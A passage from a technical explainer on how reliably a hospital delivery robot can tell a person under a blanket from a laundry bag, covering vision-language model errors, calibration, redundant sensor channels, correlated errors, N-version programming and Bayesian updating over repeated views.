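Newer systems can avoid the fixed class list. A vision-language model takes an image and a question in words, so a robot could ask it whether there might be a person under the blanket. The best of these models now answer simple questions about images very well, though not consistently.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, more than half of them with images. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers from all the models, most often a misjudged position or direction, or a miscount. In 16% of the failed cases, the error involved an object that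 was partly hidden or overlapped with others.

If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The models actually do so more often because their errors cluster. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six attempts. In one group of spatial-relations questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Asking again, or asking another model, would often have produced another wrong answer.

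The researchers chose questions that some earlier model had answered wrongly, so the test is harder than everyday scenes and these numbers are not error rates for a hospital. Human raters scored 90.8% on the original question of each group. They had the least trouble with the visual questions, which were the hardest for the models. Longer reasoning helped the models little on those questions. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

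A robot could also use the confidence a model states in its answer. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) had small vision-language models describe an image, reason about it, answer a question and state their confidence. They then replaced the description with a different one. One model's stated confidence hardly changed in about 40% of the comparisons. The share was 82% to 90% for a version of that model trained with *VL-Calibration* (2026), a method that separates confidence in what the model sees from confidence in its reasoning. A larger model trained in the same way had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.08, so a model can look well calibrated while its confidence depends little on its description of the image.

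Poor light makes this worse. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) tested two small models on photographs of food with four possible answers each. Cutting the brightness to 15% and adding noise reduced one model's accuracy from 99% to 22%, no better than guessing, but its average stated confidence was still 0.87. A separate measure of confidence, the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, fell by only 0.06. A temperature fitted on clear images made calibration worse, raising the ECE from 0.65 to 0.76. The study used only 100 photographs and darkened them artificially, and larger models may do better. Still, a robot that runs a small model on board should probably check the brightness of the image first.

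### Would a better classifier be enough?

Models are improving quickly, so the hospital could reasonably ask whether to wait for a better one. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra passed 83% of the question groups consistently and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra passed 92%, so the remaining failures fell by more than half. Calibration is also improving. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports an ECE above 55% without correction and often below 15% with a new training method, on a test that moves from photographs to sketches. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) improves on ordinary temperature scaling in almost all cases for detectors that locate objects in three dimensions.

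Better calibration gives the robot a more accurate probability, which helps it decide when to be careful, but does not by itself reduce the number of mistakes. Suppose the 0.02 for "person" is exactly right. If the robot treats every such heap as a bag, it still mistakes a person for a bag in 1 of every 50. To meet the limit of one miss in 20 million encounters, it would have to be careful even when the stated probability of a person is tiny, and it would then stop for almost everything.

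The budget requires an average of a million hours between misses, and this classifier averages five. One ten times as good would average 50 hours, and one a hundred times as good would average 500, or about three weeks of continuous driving. If each new generation of models halved the miss rate, reaching a million hours would take about 18 generations. The last halvings would have to come from rare cases, such as the person under the blanket, for which there are few training images.

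The case for relying on a better classifier is much stronger under the looser budget that covers only injuries and assumes the robot also has a laser scanner. A new model might well close that twofold gap, but the robot would still depend on a second channel, the scanner.

Proving a very low miss rate is also difficult. In *Safer Than Perception*, Fränzle and Hein argue that society will accept dangerous errors by automated vehicles only at rates far below what any learned perception system can achieve or guarantee. They propose changing the condition on which the vehicle acts, so that many misreadings no longer matter. A car that has to steer around something in its lane does not need to distinguish a tyre from a rubbish container. But misreading a pedestrian as a waste bin can be dangerous, because the car may then treat the place where the pedestrian is standing as safe to drive through.

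To guarantee through conformal prediction that the prediction set leaves out "person" for at most 1 in 20 million people, the developers would need a calibration set of about 20 million encounters with people. At 20 encounters an hour, one robot would have to drive for a million hours to collect them. Engineers could reuse the recordings for a new classifier, but they would need new recordings for a different camera or a darker ward.

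## How much a second or third channel helps

Each channel in the example misses 1 person in 100, while the error budget allows one miss in 20 million encounters. If the channels make their mistakes independently, two channels would both miss the same person in 1 in 10,000 encounters (0.01 × 0.01), three in 1 in a million, and four in 1 in 100 million. Four mediocre channels would then meet the budget, and the hospital would not have to wait for a near-perfect classifier.

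This multiplication is valid only if the errors are independent, and channels that observe the same scene rarely err independently.

### Voting rules and their price

The robot needs a rule that turns several readings into one. A k-out-of-n rule reports a person when at least k of n channels do. If the channels are independent and each misses with probability p, the rule misses with probability

sum over j from 0 to k − 1 of C(n, j) × (1 − p)ʲ × pⁿ⁻ʲ.

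Here j is the number of channels that detect the person, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j channels from n. A two-out-of-three rule misses if all three channels do, or if exactly two do, which can happen in three ways:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.000001 + 0.000297 ≈ 0.0003.

So the rule misses a person in about 3 of 10,000 encounters. Designers can calculate false alarms in a similar way. The rule raises a false alarm when at least k channels do, and each channel raises one in 2 of 100 scenes without a person.

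| Rule | Misses per 10,000 encounters | False alarms per 10,000 scenes without a person | Average time between misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| one channel | 100 | 200 | 5 hours |
| 1 out of 2 | 1 | 396 | 500 hours |
| 2 out of 2 | 199 | 4 | 2.5 hours |
| 1 out of 3 | 0.01 | 588 | 50,000 hours |
| 2 out of 3 | 3 | 12 | 168 hours |
| 3 out of 3 | 297 | 0.08 | 1.7 hours |

With the "any of three" rule, the robot misses very few people but raises a false alarm in 5.9% of scenes with no person in them. If it stops each time, it will often block the corridor. The two-out-of-three rule produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a single channel, which explains its popularity, but it still misses about 6,000 times as many people as the budget allows.

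Under a one-out-of-n rule, the robot raises a false alarm whenever any one channel does. Coates and Ng faced this problem in *Multi-Camera Object Detection for Robotics* (2010), when they taught software to find claw hammers in their laboratory. A hammer looks different from each side, so they trained 18 classifiers, each for a narrow range of orientations. Developers commonly combine such classifiers by taking the strongest response. The combined detector then produces the false positives of all its members, up to 18 times as many as a single classifier.

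Coates and Ng mounted two cameras slightly less than a metre apart and photographed 15 scenes with up to three hammers each. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a detector that finds every hammer and reports nothing else. Taking the strongest response in a single image scored 0.86. Matching the detections from the two cameras and combining their probabilities raised the score to 0.89. Zooming in on each candidate and running the classifiers again on the close-ups raised it to 0.97, a larger gain than the second camera gave.

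Coates and Ng combined the probabilities by assuming that the two images were independent once the true label was fixed, although they noted that the classifier outputs were highly correlated.

### When two channels miss the same people

The error correlation, written ρ, measures how strongly two channels tend to be wrong on the same scenes. Let A equal 1 when one channel misses a person and 0 when it detects that person, and let B do the same for the other channel. If each channel misses with probability p, then A and B both have a mean of p and a variance of p(1 − p). Their covariance is the difference between the actual rate of joint misses and the rate under independence, P(both miss) − p². The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance:

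ρ = (P(both miss) − p²) ÷ (p(1 − p)).

Solving for the joint misses gives

P(both miss) = ρp(1 − p) + p².

With p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.6, the probability that both channels miss is 0.00594 + 0.0001 = 0.00604. The second channel therefore reduces misses by a factor of 1.7, rather than the factor of 100 expected if the channels failed independently. The robot overlooks somebody about every 8 hours, compared with every 500 hours if failures were independent.

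| Error correlation | Both miss, per 10,000 encounters | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100-fold |
| 0.01 | 2 | 50-fold |
| 0.1 | 11 | 9-fold |
| 0.25 | 26 | 4-fold |
| 0.6 | 60 | 1.7-fold |
| 1 | 100 | none |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would count as negligible in most fields, doubles the number of joint misses, because p² is so small that the term with ρ exceeds it once ρ is larger than about p. At ρ = 0.6, when one channel misses a person, the other misses the same person about 60% of the time, compared with 1% if their misses were independent.

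Correlation also reduces the number of false alarms a second channel adds. If the false alarms have a correlation of 0.6 too, a one-out-of-two rule produces them in 2.8% of scenes, compared with 4.0% if they were independent. At a correlation of 1, the second channel adds no false alarms, but it doesn't prevent any misses either.

### Hard scenes

Two channels that share no wiring or code can still err together, because some scenes are hard for both. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the mathematics of this for computer programs. They imagined a large population of programs written separately to the same specification. Some share of these programs fails on each input, and later researchers call that share the input's difficulty.

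If an engineer draws two programs at random, the chance that both fail on a given input is the difficulty squared. The overall rate of joint failure is the average over all inputs:

P(both fail) = average of difficulty² = p² + variance of difficulty.

Independence therefore requires zero variance, so every input must be equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together in 26% of tosses instead of 25%. Neither coin influences the other, so the extra percentage point comes entirely from the changing conditions.

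The effect is much larger when errors are rare and concentrated. Suppose a tenth of the scenes in the corridor are hard, each channel misses 10% of the people in them, and no channel ever misses anyone in the other scenes. The average miss rate is still 1 in 100. But two channels both miss in

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

of encounters, ten times as often as independence predicts. Three channels all miss a hundred times as often as predicted. The correlation between two channels in this example is only 0.09.

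In the worst case, 1 person in 100 is invisible to every channel, perhaps because they are under a blanket, and everyone else is easy to see. The average miss rate is again 1 in 100, but adding channels does not lower it.

Majority voting can increase misses on the hardest scenes. If each of three channels independently misses a covered person 60% of the time, a rule that requires two channels to detect the person misses them 65% of the time, while a rule that requires only one misses them 22% of the time. Eckhardt and Lee show that, when more than half of the program versions fail on some inputs, adding versions can raise the failure rate of the whole system.

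In a milder example of theirs, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and each of the rest causes at most a tenth of the programs to fail. A single program fails on an average of 2 in 10,000 inputs. If programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would fail on fewer than 1 input in a billion. Because the example assumes that some inputs are harder than others, it takes 17 programs to get below that rate.

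The formula assumes that both channels come from one population and that the same scenes are hard for both. For two different kinds of channel, designers have to average the product of their difficulties. This average can even fall below p² if the scenes that are hard for a camera are easy for a thermal sensor, and the argument for combining different kinds of sensor depends on this possibility.

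Improving redundant programs can also make them less diverse. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging affects such programs. Each program becomes more reliable, but the remaining errors may be more alike. This could happen with the delivery robot if engineers tuned its camera and radar software on the same recorded scenes.

### Programs written separately

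Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students, nine in Virginia and 18 in California, each write the same program without discussing it with each other. The program reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each version had passed 200 tests, the researchers ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared their output with that of a reference program.

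Six of the versions never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 such cases would be expected if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

Versions written by separate teams still failed together. One Virginia version failed 323 times, and one California version failed on every one of those occasions. The California version failed 936 times in all, so chance alone would produce less than one joint failure on average. The correlation between the two is 0.59, almost the same as in the corridor example. Some of the shared faults were subtle mistakes in geometry. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. Others forgot one of the ways three points can lie on a straight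 line.

Knight and Leveson stressed that their result concerned one small program and that voting might still be worthwhile. Supporters of the method criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They varied the model, the software around it and the programming language, and 48 versions passed the entry test. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against an expected 115. Many joint failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which switching models or languages does not fix.

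Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three versions. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group with a majority vote, and 11,844 groups did not fail at all. A threefold improvement is useful, especially when extra versions are easy to generate, but it falls far short of what the robot needs.

### The beta factor

Safety engineers have long had a simpler way to allow for joint failures, Fleming's beta-factor model. It divides each component's failure rate into failures that affect only that component and failures from events that take out the whole group. Beta is the fraction that comes from the shared events. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes the model as still the default for common-cause failures in standards such as IEC 61508, a general functional safety standard. The paper gives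 a typical beta of 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher values when the components share their environment, design or maintenance. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* lists a common-cause factor among the inputs for calculating the failure rate of machine controls under ISO 13849.

If designers borrow the model for missed people, the chance that two channels both miss is

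βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With β = 0.05, two channels have a joint miss rate of about 0.0006, a 17-fold improvement over one channel. Further channels soon stop helping, because a shared event defeats all of them. The joint miss rate can never fall below βp, which here is 0.0005, or 10,000 times the budget.

Software tends to have a much higher beta than hardware when the redundant units run the same code. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) examined a nuclear reactor's shutdown system with four redundant divisions and little diversity in their software. The method gave a beta of 0.123 for hardware and 0.568 for software. In the corridor, a beta of 0.568 would reduce the benefit of a second channel to a factor of 1.75.

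Engineers get these values, usually 1% to 10%, from scoring tables in which they rate features such as separation and safety culture. Like the performance levels, the values describe faults, and nobody has established that the same range applies to classifiers that misread a scene while working as designed.

### Neural networks that err together

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured the correlation for image classifiers. They trained pairs of small neural networks on two image sets, one of handwritten letters and one of small colour photographs of animals and machines. The networks in each pair had the same or separate training images, the same or different architectures, and the same or different methods of setting their starting values. The researchers ran each of the eight combinations ten times.

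| Training images | Correlation, letters | Correlation, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| same | 0.71 | 0.73 to 0.74 |
| separate | 0.57 to 0.58 | 0.65 to 0.66 |

Changing the architecture or starting values had almost no effect. Training the networks on separate images helped somewhat, but the networks in those pairs were also less accurate on average. Statistical tests rejected independence in all eight combinations.

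Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted the images by how uncertain the two networks were. The correlation between the networks' errors fell to between 0.23 and 0.45 for the most uncertain images, but was close to 1 for the most certain ones. When both networks were very sure, they were almost always wrong on the same images. If uncertainty captured difficulty perfectly, and difficulty were the only reason for joint errors, the correlation should have been zero among images of similar uncertainty. The networks probably made few errors when they were very sure, so the exact values may not mean much. Still, a second network on the same image may be least useful in cases like the heap that the camera labels "bag" with a confidence of 0.97.

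The researchers then tried to train the networks to make different mistakes. Whenever one network got an image wrong, they penalised the other for giving that wrong label a high probability. A moderate penalty lowered the correlation between errors on letters to about 0.5 and raised the pair's accuracy by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%. A very strong penalty lowered the correlation below 0.3 but also cut the networks' average accuracy from more than 91% to about 72%. With five networks and a strong penalty, one network got only 39% of the letters right. A lower correlation doesn't help the robot if it comes from networks making many more mistakes of their own.

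Different views worked better when the researchers showed five networks the same three-dimensional model of a handwritten digit, each from a different angle. The average correlation was about 0.24 without any special training, and the penalty did not improve the group's results. Individually, the networks recognised 70% to 82% of the digits, and at least one of the five was right in 97% of cases. All five were wrong on the other 3%, compared with about 0.1% if their errors had been independent.

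The digits and letters are far simpler than a hospital corridor, and the last experiment used different projections of one object in place of separate sensors. Gottschalk and colleagues caution that their findings do not directly apply to combinations such as camera, lidar and radar. The experiments do show that designers cannot assume networks are independent just because they were trained separately.

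### What correlation does to the amount of testing

Redundancy could also make a safety target easier to prove. If testers observe no misses in N encounters, they can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 3 ÷ N. To confirm directly that the rate is below one in 20 million, they would need 60 million encounters without a miss, or 3 million hours of driving.

If two channels are independent, each only has to reach the square root of the target miss rate, or about one miss in 4,500 encounters. Testers can show this with roughly 16,500 error-free encounters per channel, a number that allows for the slightly higher confidence they need in each channel to be 95% confident about the pair. One robot can collect that many in about five weeks of continuous driving, so the test is practical, although the channels in the example are not good enough to pass it.

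If the channels' misses have a correlation of just 0.01, each channel can miss no more than about 1 person in 200,000, and the test grows to some 740,000 encounters per channel, or more than four years of driving.

Gottschalk and colleagues made the same calculation for self-driving cars. They wanted evidence that perception is safe enough for a car to cause 10 to 100 times fewer deaths than human drivers. They counted only one image for every 1 to 10 metres of driving because successive frames are similar. The results below use their most favourable assumptions.

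| Design | Labelled images needed |
|---|---|
| one system | 1.5 trillion |
| two independent subsystems | 52 million |
| three independent subsystems | 1.5 million |
| two subsystems, correlation 0.01 | 37 billion |
| three subsystems, correlations 0.01 | 5 billion |

At the correlations they measured in their experiments, redundancy would reduce the amount of data by a factor of ten at most.

Proving that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. In the corridor, the correlation would have to be no higher than about 0.0002, and showing this would take more than 50 million encounters even if the true correlation were zero.

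### Errors of newer models

Today's models are far better than the small networks of 2021, but accuracy does not make errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of up to 349 language models. When two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same company, shared an architecture or were more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, and that switching to a very different architecture may not be enough to counter this. Both studies used language models, so they are only indirect evidence about detecting people.

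Running the same model again adds even less. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), six vision-language models had to follow a path through an image and list the colours along it. Each model saw 300 images three times. Agreement between a model's runs on which images it got right ranged from 0.64 to 0.96, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When two runs of a model both failed, they gave the same wrong list of eight colours in 42% to 74% of cases.

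Designers can measure this overlap before they choose a voting rule. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) uses two numbers for a group of detectors. Coverage is roughly the share of objects that at least one detector gets right, and certainty is the share that all of them get right. If two detectors both find a person, only one finds a bicycle and neither finds a dog, coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3. The reliability of any voting rule lies between these two values, since no vote can recover an object that every detector got wrong. A blanket that fools all the robot's channels therefore lowers coverage, whatever the voting rule.

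Another measure, redundancy effectiveness, can overstate the benefit of a second channel. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) defines it as the fraction of the expected reliability gain that majority voting delivers. For the robot's one-out-of-two rule, this fraction is exactly 1 − ρ. In the example where a tenth of scenes are hard, it is 91%, even though the number of people missed by both channels is ten times what independence predicts. For rare errors, the remaining miss rate is more informative than the share of the gain.

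No theory yet lets designers skip the measurements. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists mathematical bounds on error correlation, even for simple models, as still to be worked out.

### Two subsystems in one car

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020) sets out the best-known industrial argument for redundant perception, which comes from Mobileye, a maker of driving systems. Many developers merge camera, radar and lidar data into one picture of the road, and software that relies on all three may fail when mud covers a lens. Weast instead proposes two subsystems, one with only cameras and the other with radar and lidar, each able to drive the car safely on its own.

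If two subsystems fail independently, each with probability p, both fail with probability p². Weast wants at least 10⁷ hours of driving between dangerous perception failures, which would take too much driving to prove directly. But if each subsystem averages 10⁴ hours between such failures, Weast calculates 10⁸ hours for the pair. A fleet of 100 cars can test a single subsystem in a few months.

Weast also counts an error as a failure only if it could lead to a crash. Missing an object 50 metres to the side of the road does not count, because the car would not have acted differently. Mobileye decides which errors matter using a formal model of safe driving, with minimum distances and required responses. This approach is sensible, but like the corridor budget, which counts only injuries, it leaves out delayed help. Excluding harmless errors lowers p but does not necessarily lower ρ, because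 the remaining errors may well be concentrated in hard scenes.

The calculation has a weakness, because its result depends on the unit of time. If each subsystem has a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ an hour, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁸, or once every 10⁸ hours on average. If engineers use minutes instead, the calculation gives once every 6 × 10⁹ hours, 60 times as long. The correct figure depends on how long a typical error lasts, which Weast does not include. The corridor example avoids this problem by counting encounters.

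A more serious objection is that Weast assumes the failures are independent without showing it. If failures in the same hour had a correlation of only 0.01, the pair would average about 10⁶ hours between joint failures, a tenth of the 10⁷-hour target. Meeting the target would require a correlation below 0.001. Butler and Finelli had already raised the general problem at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates, and that the informal arguments for it are too weak to justify treating it as an axiom.

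Separate subsystems remove some shared causes of error. In an example from *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), a camera system calculates an object's speed from its changing position, so position and speed errors tend to occur together. An independent radar measurement of speed would not have this flaw. But other causes can affect more than one subsystem, such as the delayed data and calibration faults that *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes.

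The two subsystems must also be able to make the same distinction. Lala (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, gives the example of a car that has to tell a plastic bag from a human being. At ten safety-critical decisions an hour, Lala calculates a limit of 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ misses per decision, almost the same as the corridor budget. Different sensors complement each other well in detecting an object, but Lala considers classification less suited to this kind of redundancy. The delivery robot's camera and laser scanner may both detect the heap. If only the camera software can label it a person or a bag, the robot has two channels for avoiding the heap but only one for deciding whether to call a nurse.

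## Looking again: repeated frames and new viewpoints

If the delivery robot can tell a person from a bag only with its camera software, the cheapest way to check the software's label is to use the camera again, because this needs no new hardware. The robot already collects 50 frames during a five-second approach. Their value depends on how much new information each frame adds to the earlier ones.

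### Updating the odds

Bayes' rule determines how much a reading should change the probability of each explanation. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of one explanation divided by the probability of the other:

odds after the reading = odds before the reading × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a reading is under one explanation than under the other. Averaged over everybody the robot meets, a "no person" report from the camera channel has a ratio of 0.98 ÷ 0.01 = 98. Heaps on the floor are harder to classify. Suppose the software labels 90% of the bags on the floor "bag", but also 10% of the people there. Each "bag" frame then has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of a bag.

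At night this corridor has two bags for every person on the floor, so the odds start at 2 to 1 in favor of a bag. One "bag" frame multiplies those odds by 9, to 18 to 1, which leaves a 5% chance of a person. If five such frames were independent, they would multiply the starting odds by 9⁵ = 59,049, and the chance of a person would drop below 1 in 100,000. At ten frames a second, the robot would appear to reach near certainty in half a second.

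The frames are not independent, because they all show the same folds of cloth. A common way to allow for this is to replace the number of frames, n, with an effective number of looks:

effective looks = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Here ρ is the correlation between the readings from any two frames of the same kind of heap. The formula gives the number of independent measurements whose average would be as precise as the average of the n correlated ones. With five frames and a correlation of 0.8, it gives 5 ÷ 4.2, or about 1.2 looks. The combined likelihood ratio is therefore 9 to the power of 1.19, or about 14.

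| Correlation between frames | Effective looks in 5 frames | Ratio after 5 frames | Ratio after 50 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 59,049 | 5 × 10⁴⁷ |
| 0.14 | 3.2 | 1,100 | 1.2 million |
| 0.42 | 1.9 | 60 | 160 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 14 | 15 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |

With a correlation of 0.8, the odds after five frames are about 27 to 1 against a person being there, a 3.5% chance, and another 45 frames barely change that.

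This discount is a heuristic. It would be exact if the classifier's scores followed a bell curve, with the same spread and correlation for bags as for people, and if every pair of frames were equally similar. In practice, neighbouring frames resemble each other more than distant ones. A correlation measured on ordinary heaps may also be too low for the dangerous ones. If the 10% of people whom the software labels "bag" are always the covered ones, and it mislabels them in every frame, the true correlation for people is 1.

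### How far apart two views must be

Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2012), in *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection*, used a model of where the camera was instead of a single correlation. Their robotic wheelchair looked for doors and signs in an office building. In their simpler model, the chance that a reading is independent of earlier ones rises linearly from 0 at the nearest earlier camera position to 1 at 3 m from it. The software averages the object's probabilities with and without a full Bayesian update, weighting the updated one by the chance of independence. In the corridor, with the odds at 18 to 1, a second "bag" frame from 0.6 m further on would count as one-fifth independent and multiply the odds by about 1.2 instead of 9.

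Their richer model uses Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process predicts a value at a new position from values measured elsewhere, and its uncertainty grows with distance from those measurements. The software uses one to predict the detector's score for this particular object from the readings taken so far. It then calculates

probability that a new reading is independent = 1 − exp(−γ × variance of the prediction),

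where γ is a constant fitted to training data. Close to an earlier camera position, the variance is almost zero and the reading counts for little. Further away, the software relies on a separate Gaussian process, which it has fitted to many objects of the same class.

Velez and colleagues compared this model with one that treats all readings as independent, in 20 simulated runs past two signs and two decoys. The robot's precision (the share of reported signs that were real) was 0.93 with the correlation model and 0.54 with the independent model. Its recall (the share of real signs that it found) was 0.72 and 0.43, respectively. With the independent model, the robot drove 23 m instead of 34 m, because a few images from neighbouring positions were enough to make its estimate look certain.

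Teacy, Julier and colleagues (2015), in *Observation Modelling for Vision-Based Target Search by Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, measured how quickly the dependence fades as the camera moves. They flew a quadrotor 1 to 40 m above people in various poses on peatland, rough pasture and rocky coast, and collected about 10,000 images. The classifier's scores for the same patch of ground had a correlation of up to 0.42 when the camera positions were 1 m apart, and 0.14 at 5 m. A robot on the ground may gain more from a 1 m step, because the change of angle matters as well as the distance moved. A 1 m sidestep turns the line of sight to an object 3 m away by 18 degrees, but by only 3 degrees if the object is 20 m away.

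Modelling the correlation cut the mean squared error of the estimated probability by up to 66% on hard patches of ground, meaning those that at least one of the compared methods had misjudged at some point. On easy patches, every method soon came close to zero error, though the correlated model took slightly longer because it needs more evidence to reach the same confidence.

### Noisy classifiers and uncertain positions

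A long run of weak evidence can mislead the robot too. Omidshafiei, Lopez and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Noise Inference for Robust Real-time Probabilistic Object Classification*, trained a classifier on 100 photographs of each of three small vehicles in a well-lit room. They then filmed the same vehicles from a flying quadrotor, under different lighting and on textured backgrounds. When the filmed vehicle was another quadrotor, the classifier spread its probability almost evenly over the three classes. An ordinary Bayesian filter, which updates the probabilities frame by frame, settled on the wrong class and drove the probability of the right one toward zero as more frames came in.

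Such a filter magnifies small biases. If the classifier gives the wrong class 0.36 and the right one 0.32 in every frame, the ratio is only 1.125 per frame, but the product over 75 frames is almost 7,000.

Omidshafiei and colleagues therefore estimated how widely the classifier's outputs scatter for each class. The software learns this from the outputs without needing the correct labels. If outputs for quadrotors are usually scattered and outputs for cars are usually close to 1, a reading spread evenly across the classes suggests a quadrotor. With this correction, the filter identified the quadrotor after seven frames, and the whole system ran on board at about 13 frames a second. In simulation, the filter always found the right class within ten readings, while the other methods generally needed four to five times as many to match it.

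The method still multiplies the frames as if they were independent once the amount of scatter is known. It would probably not help with the blanket, because a steady 0.97 for "bag" looks like a reading with very little noise.

A model of how an object looks from each position also requires the robot to know its own position. In *Bayesian Viewpoint-Dependent Robust Classification under Model and Localization Uncertainty*, Feldman and Indelman simulated a robot that drives in a straight line past an object and assigns it to one of three classes. When they shifted the robot's position estimate by 8 units, a viewpoint model similar to that of Teacy and colleagues compared each reading with the wrong part of its map. It chose the wrong class with high confidence until about the 16th reading. Simple Bayesian updating, which uses no such map, was unaffected. Feldman and Indelman's method, which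 averages over many possible robot positions, recovered from the error.

Simple updating did worse in another of their simulations, where the robot's position was exact but the classifier was noisy. From one angle, the object looked like another class, which shifted the simple method's estimate towards that wrong class. A viewpoint model can treat the same reading as evidence for the right class, because its map records that objects of the right class look like the other one from that angle.

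Feldman and Indelman (2020), in *Spatially-dependent Bayesian semantic perception under model and localization uncertainty*, moved the test to computer-rendered scenes with a chest, a crate and a desk. They painted one side of the crate a plain colour to make it unfamiliar to the neural network, and generated 300 random camera tracks around it. They also used real photographs to check how the method handled position errors. They report that it handles position errors and unfamiliar appearances better than the alternatives.

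The method still has two practical limits in the corridor. It assumes that the object's orientation is known, but nobody can tell in advance which way a person under a blanket is facing. It can also require a lot of computation. In its basic form, part of the calculation grows with the fourth power of the number of views, so 50 frames can take up to 10,000 times as much work as five. Discarding near-identical frames first avoids most of this work and loses little information.

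### Choosing the next view

A robot that films the heap while driving past gets new viewpoints by accident. *Active Visual Perception* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "active" for a system that chooses a movement partly for the images it is expected to produce.

To compare possible movements, many planners calculate the expected information gain. They measure uncertainty as entropy, in bits. If p is the probability of a person,

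entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 1 bit at even odds and 0 when the answer is certain. The expected gain from a view is the current entropy minus the average entropy after that view, with each possible result weighted by its probability.

In the corridor, the chance that the heap is a person is 3.5% after five frames, which leaves 0.22 bits of uncertainty. Suppose one step to the side, which takes 4 seconds, would bring the far edge of the blanket into view. If a person is lying there, the software detects a hand with a probability of 0.6. If the heap is a bag, it mistakenly reports a hand with a probability of 0.01.

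| Result of the new view | Probability of this result | Chance of a person afterwards | Entropy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| hand | 3.1% | 69% | 0.90 bits |
| no hand | 96.9% | 1.5% | 0.11 bits |

The average entropy after the step is 0.134 bits, so the expected gain is about 0.09 bits. A sixth frame from the old position would add almost nothing, raising the combined ratio for "bag" only from 13.7 to 14.0.

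The hand leaves the robot less certain than it was before, though it is the most useful thing the camera could have found. Bits alone also do not show whether the step is worth 4 seconds. Velez and colleagues solved this by pricing travel and mistakes in the same unit. In their wheelchair trials a wrong decision cost as much as 16 m of driving, and the planner minimised

cost of travel + expected cost of a wrong decision.

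Suppose the hospital counts driving past a person on the floor as 1,000 seconds of delay, and calling a nurse to a laundry bag as 60 seconds. Without another look, the expected delay is 0.035 × 1,000 = 35 seconds for driving on and 0.965 × 60 = 58 seconds for calling a nurse, so the robot drives on. If it takes the step, it can call a nurse when it detects a hand and drive on when it does not, which reduces the expected delay from its decision to 15 seconds. The step saves 20 seconds and adds 4, so the robot should take it.

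The robot can use the same calculation to decide when to stop looking. Suppose it has found no hand, and another 4-second step might reveal a foot. If the probability of detecting a foot is 0.3 when a person is lying there, and the probability of reporting one on a bag is again 0.01, the expected saving is 3.8 seconds. That is less than the 4 seconds the step takes, so the robot should stop looking.

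These results depend heavily on the penalties used. If the hospital counts a missed person as a loss of 10,000 seconds, calling a nurse is the better choice from the start. It remains the better choice after a view without a hand, because the remaining 1.5% chance of a person means an expected loss of 145 seconds. The sideways step can't change what the robot does, so it has no value and the robot should call at once.

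Velez and colleagues tested this trade-off on the real wheelchair by comparing their planner with a greedy one, which always goes to the most informative view, however far away, until its estimate passes a threshold.

| Task | Planner | Precision | Recall | Average path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doors, 10 trials each | weighs travel cost | 0.70 | 0.70 | 92 m |
| doors, 10 trials each | greedy | 0.53 | 0.60 | 154 m |
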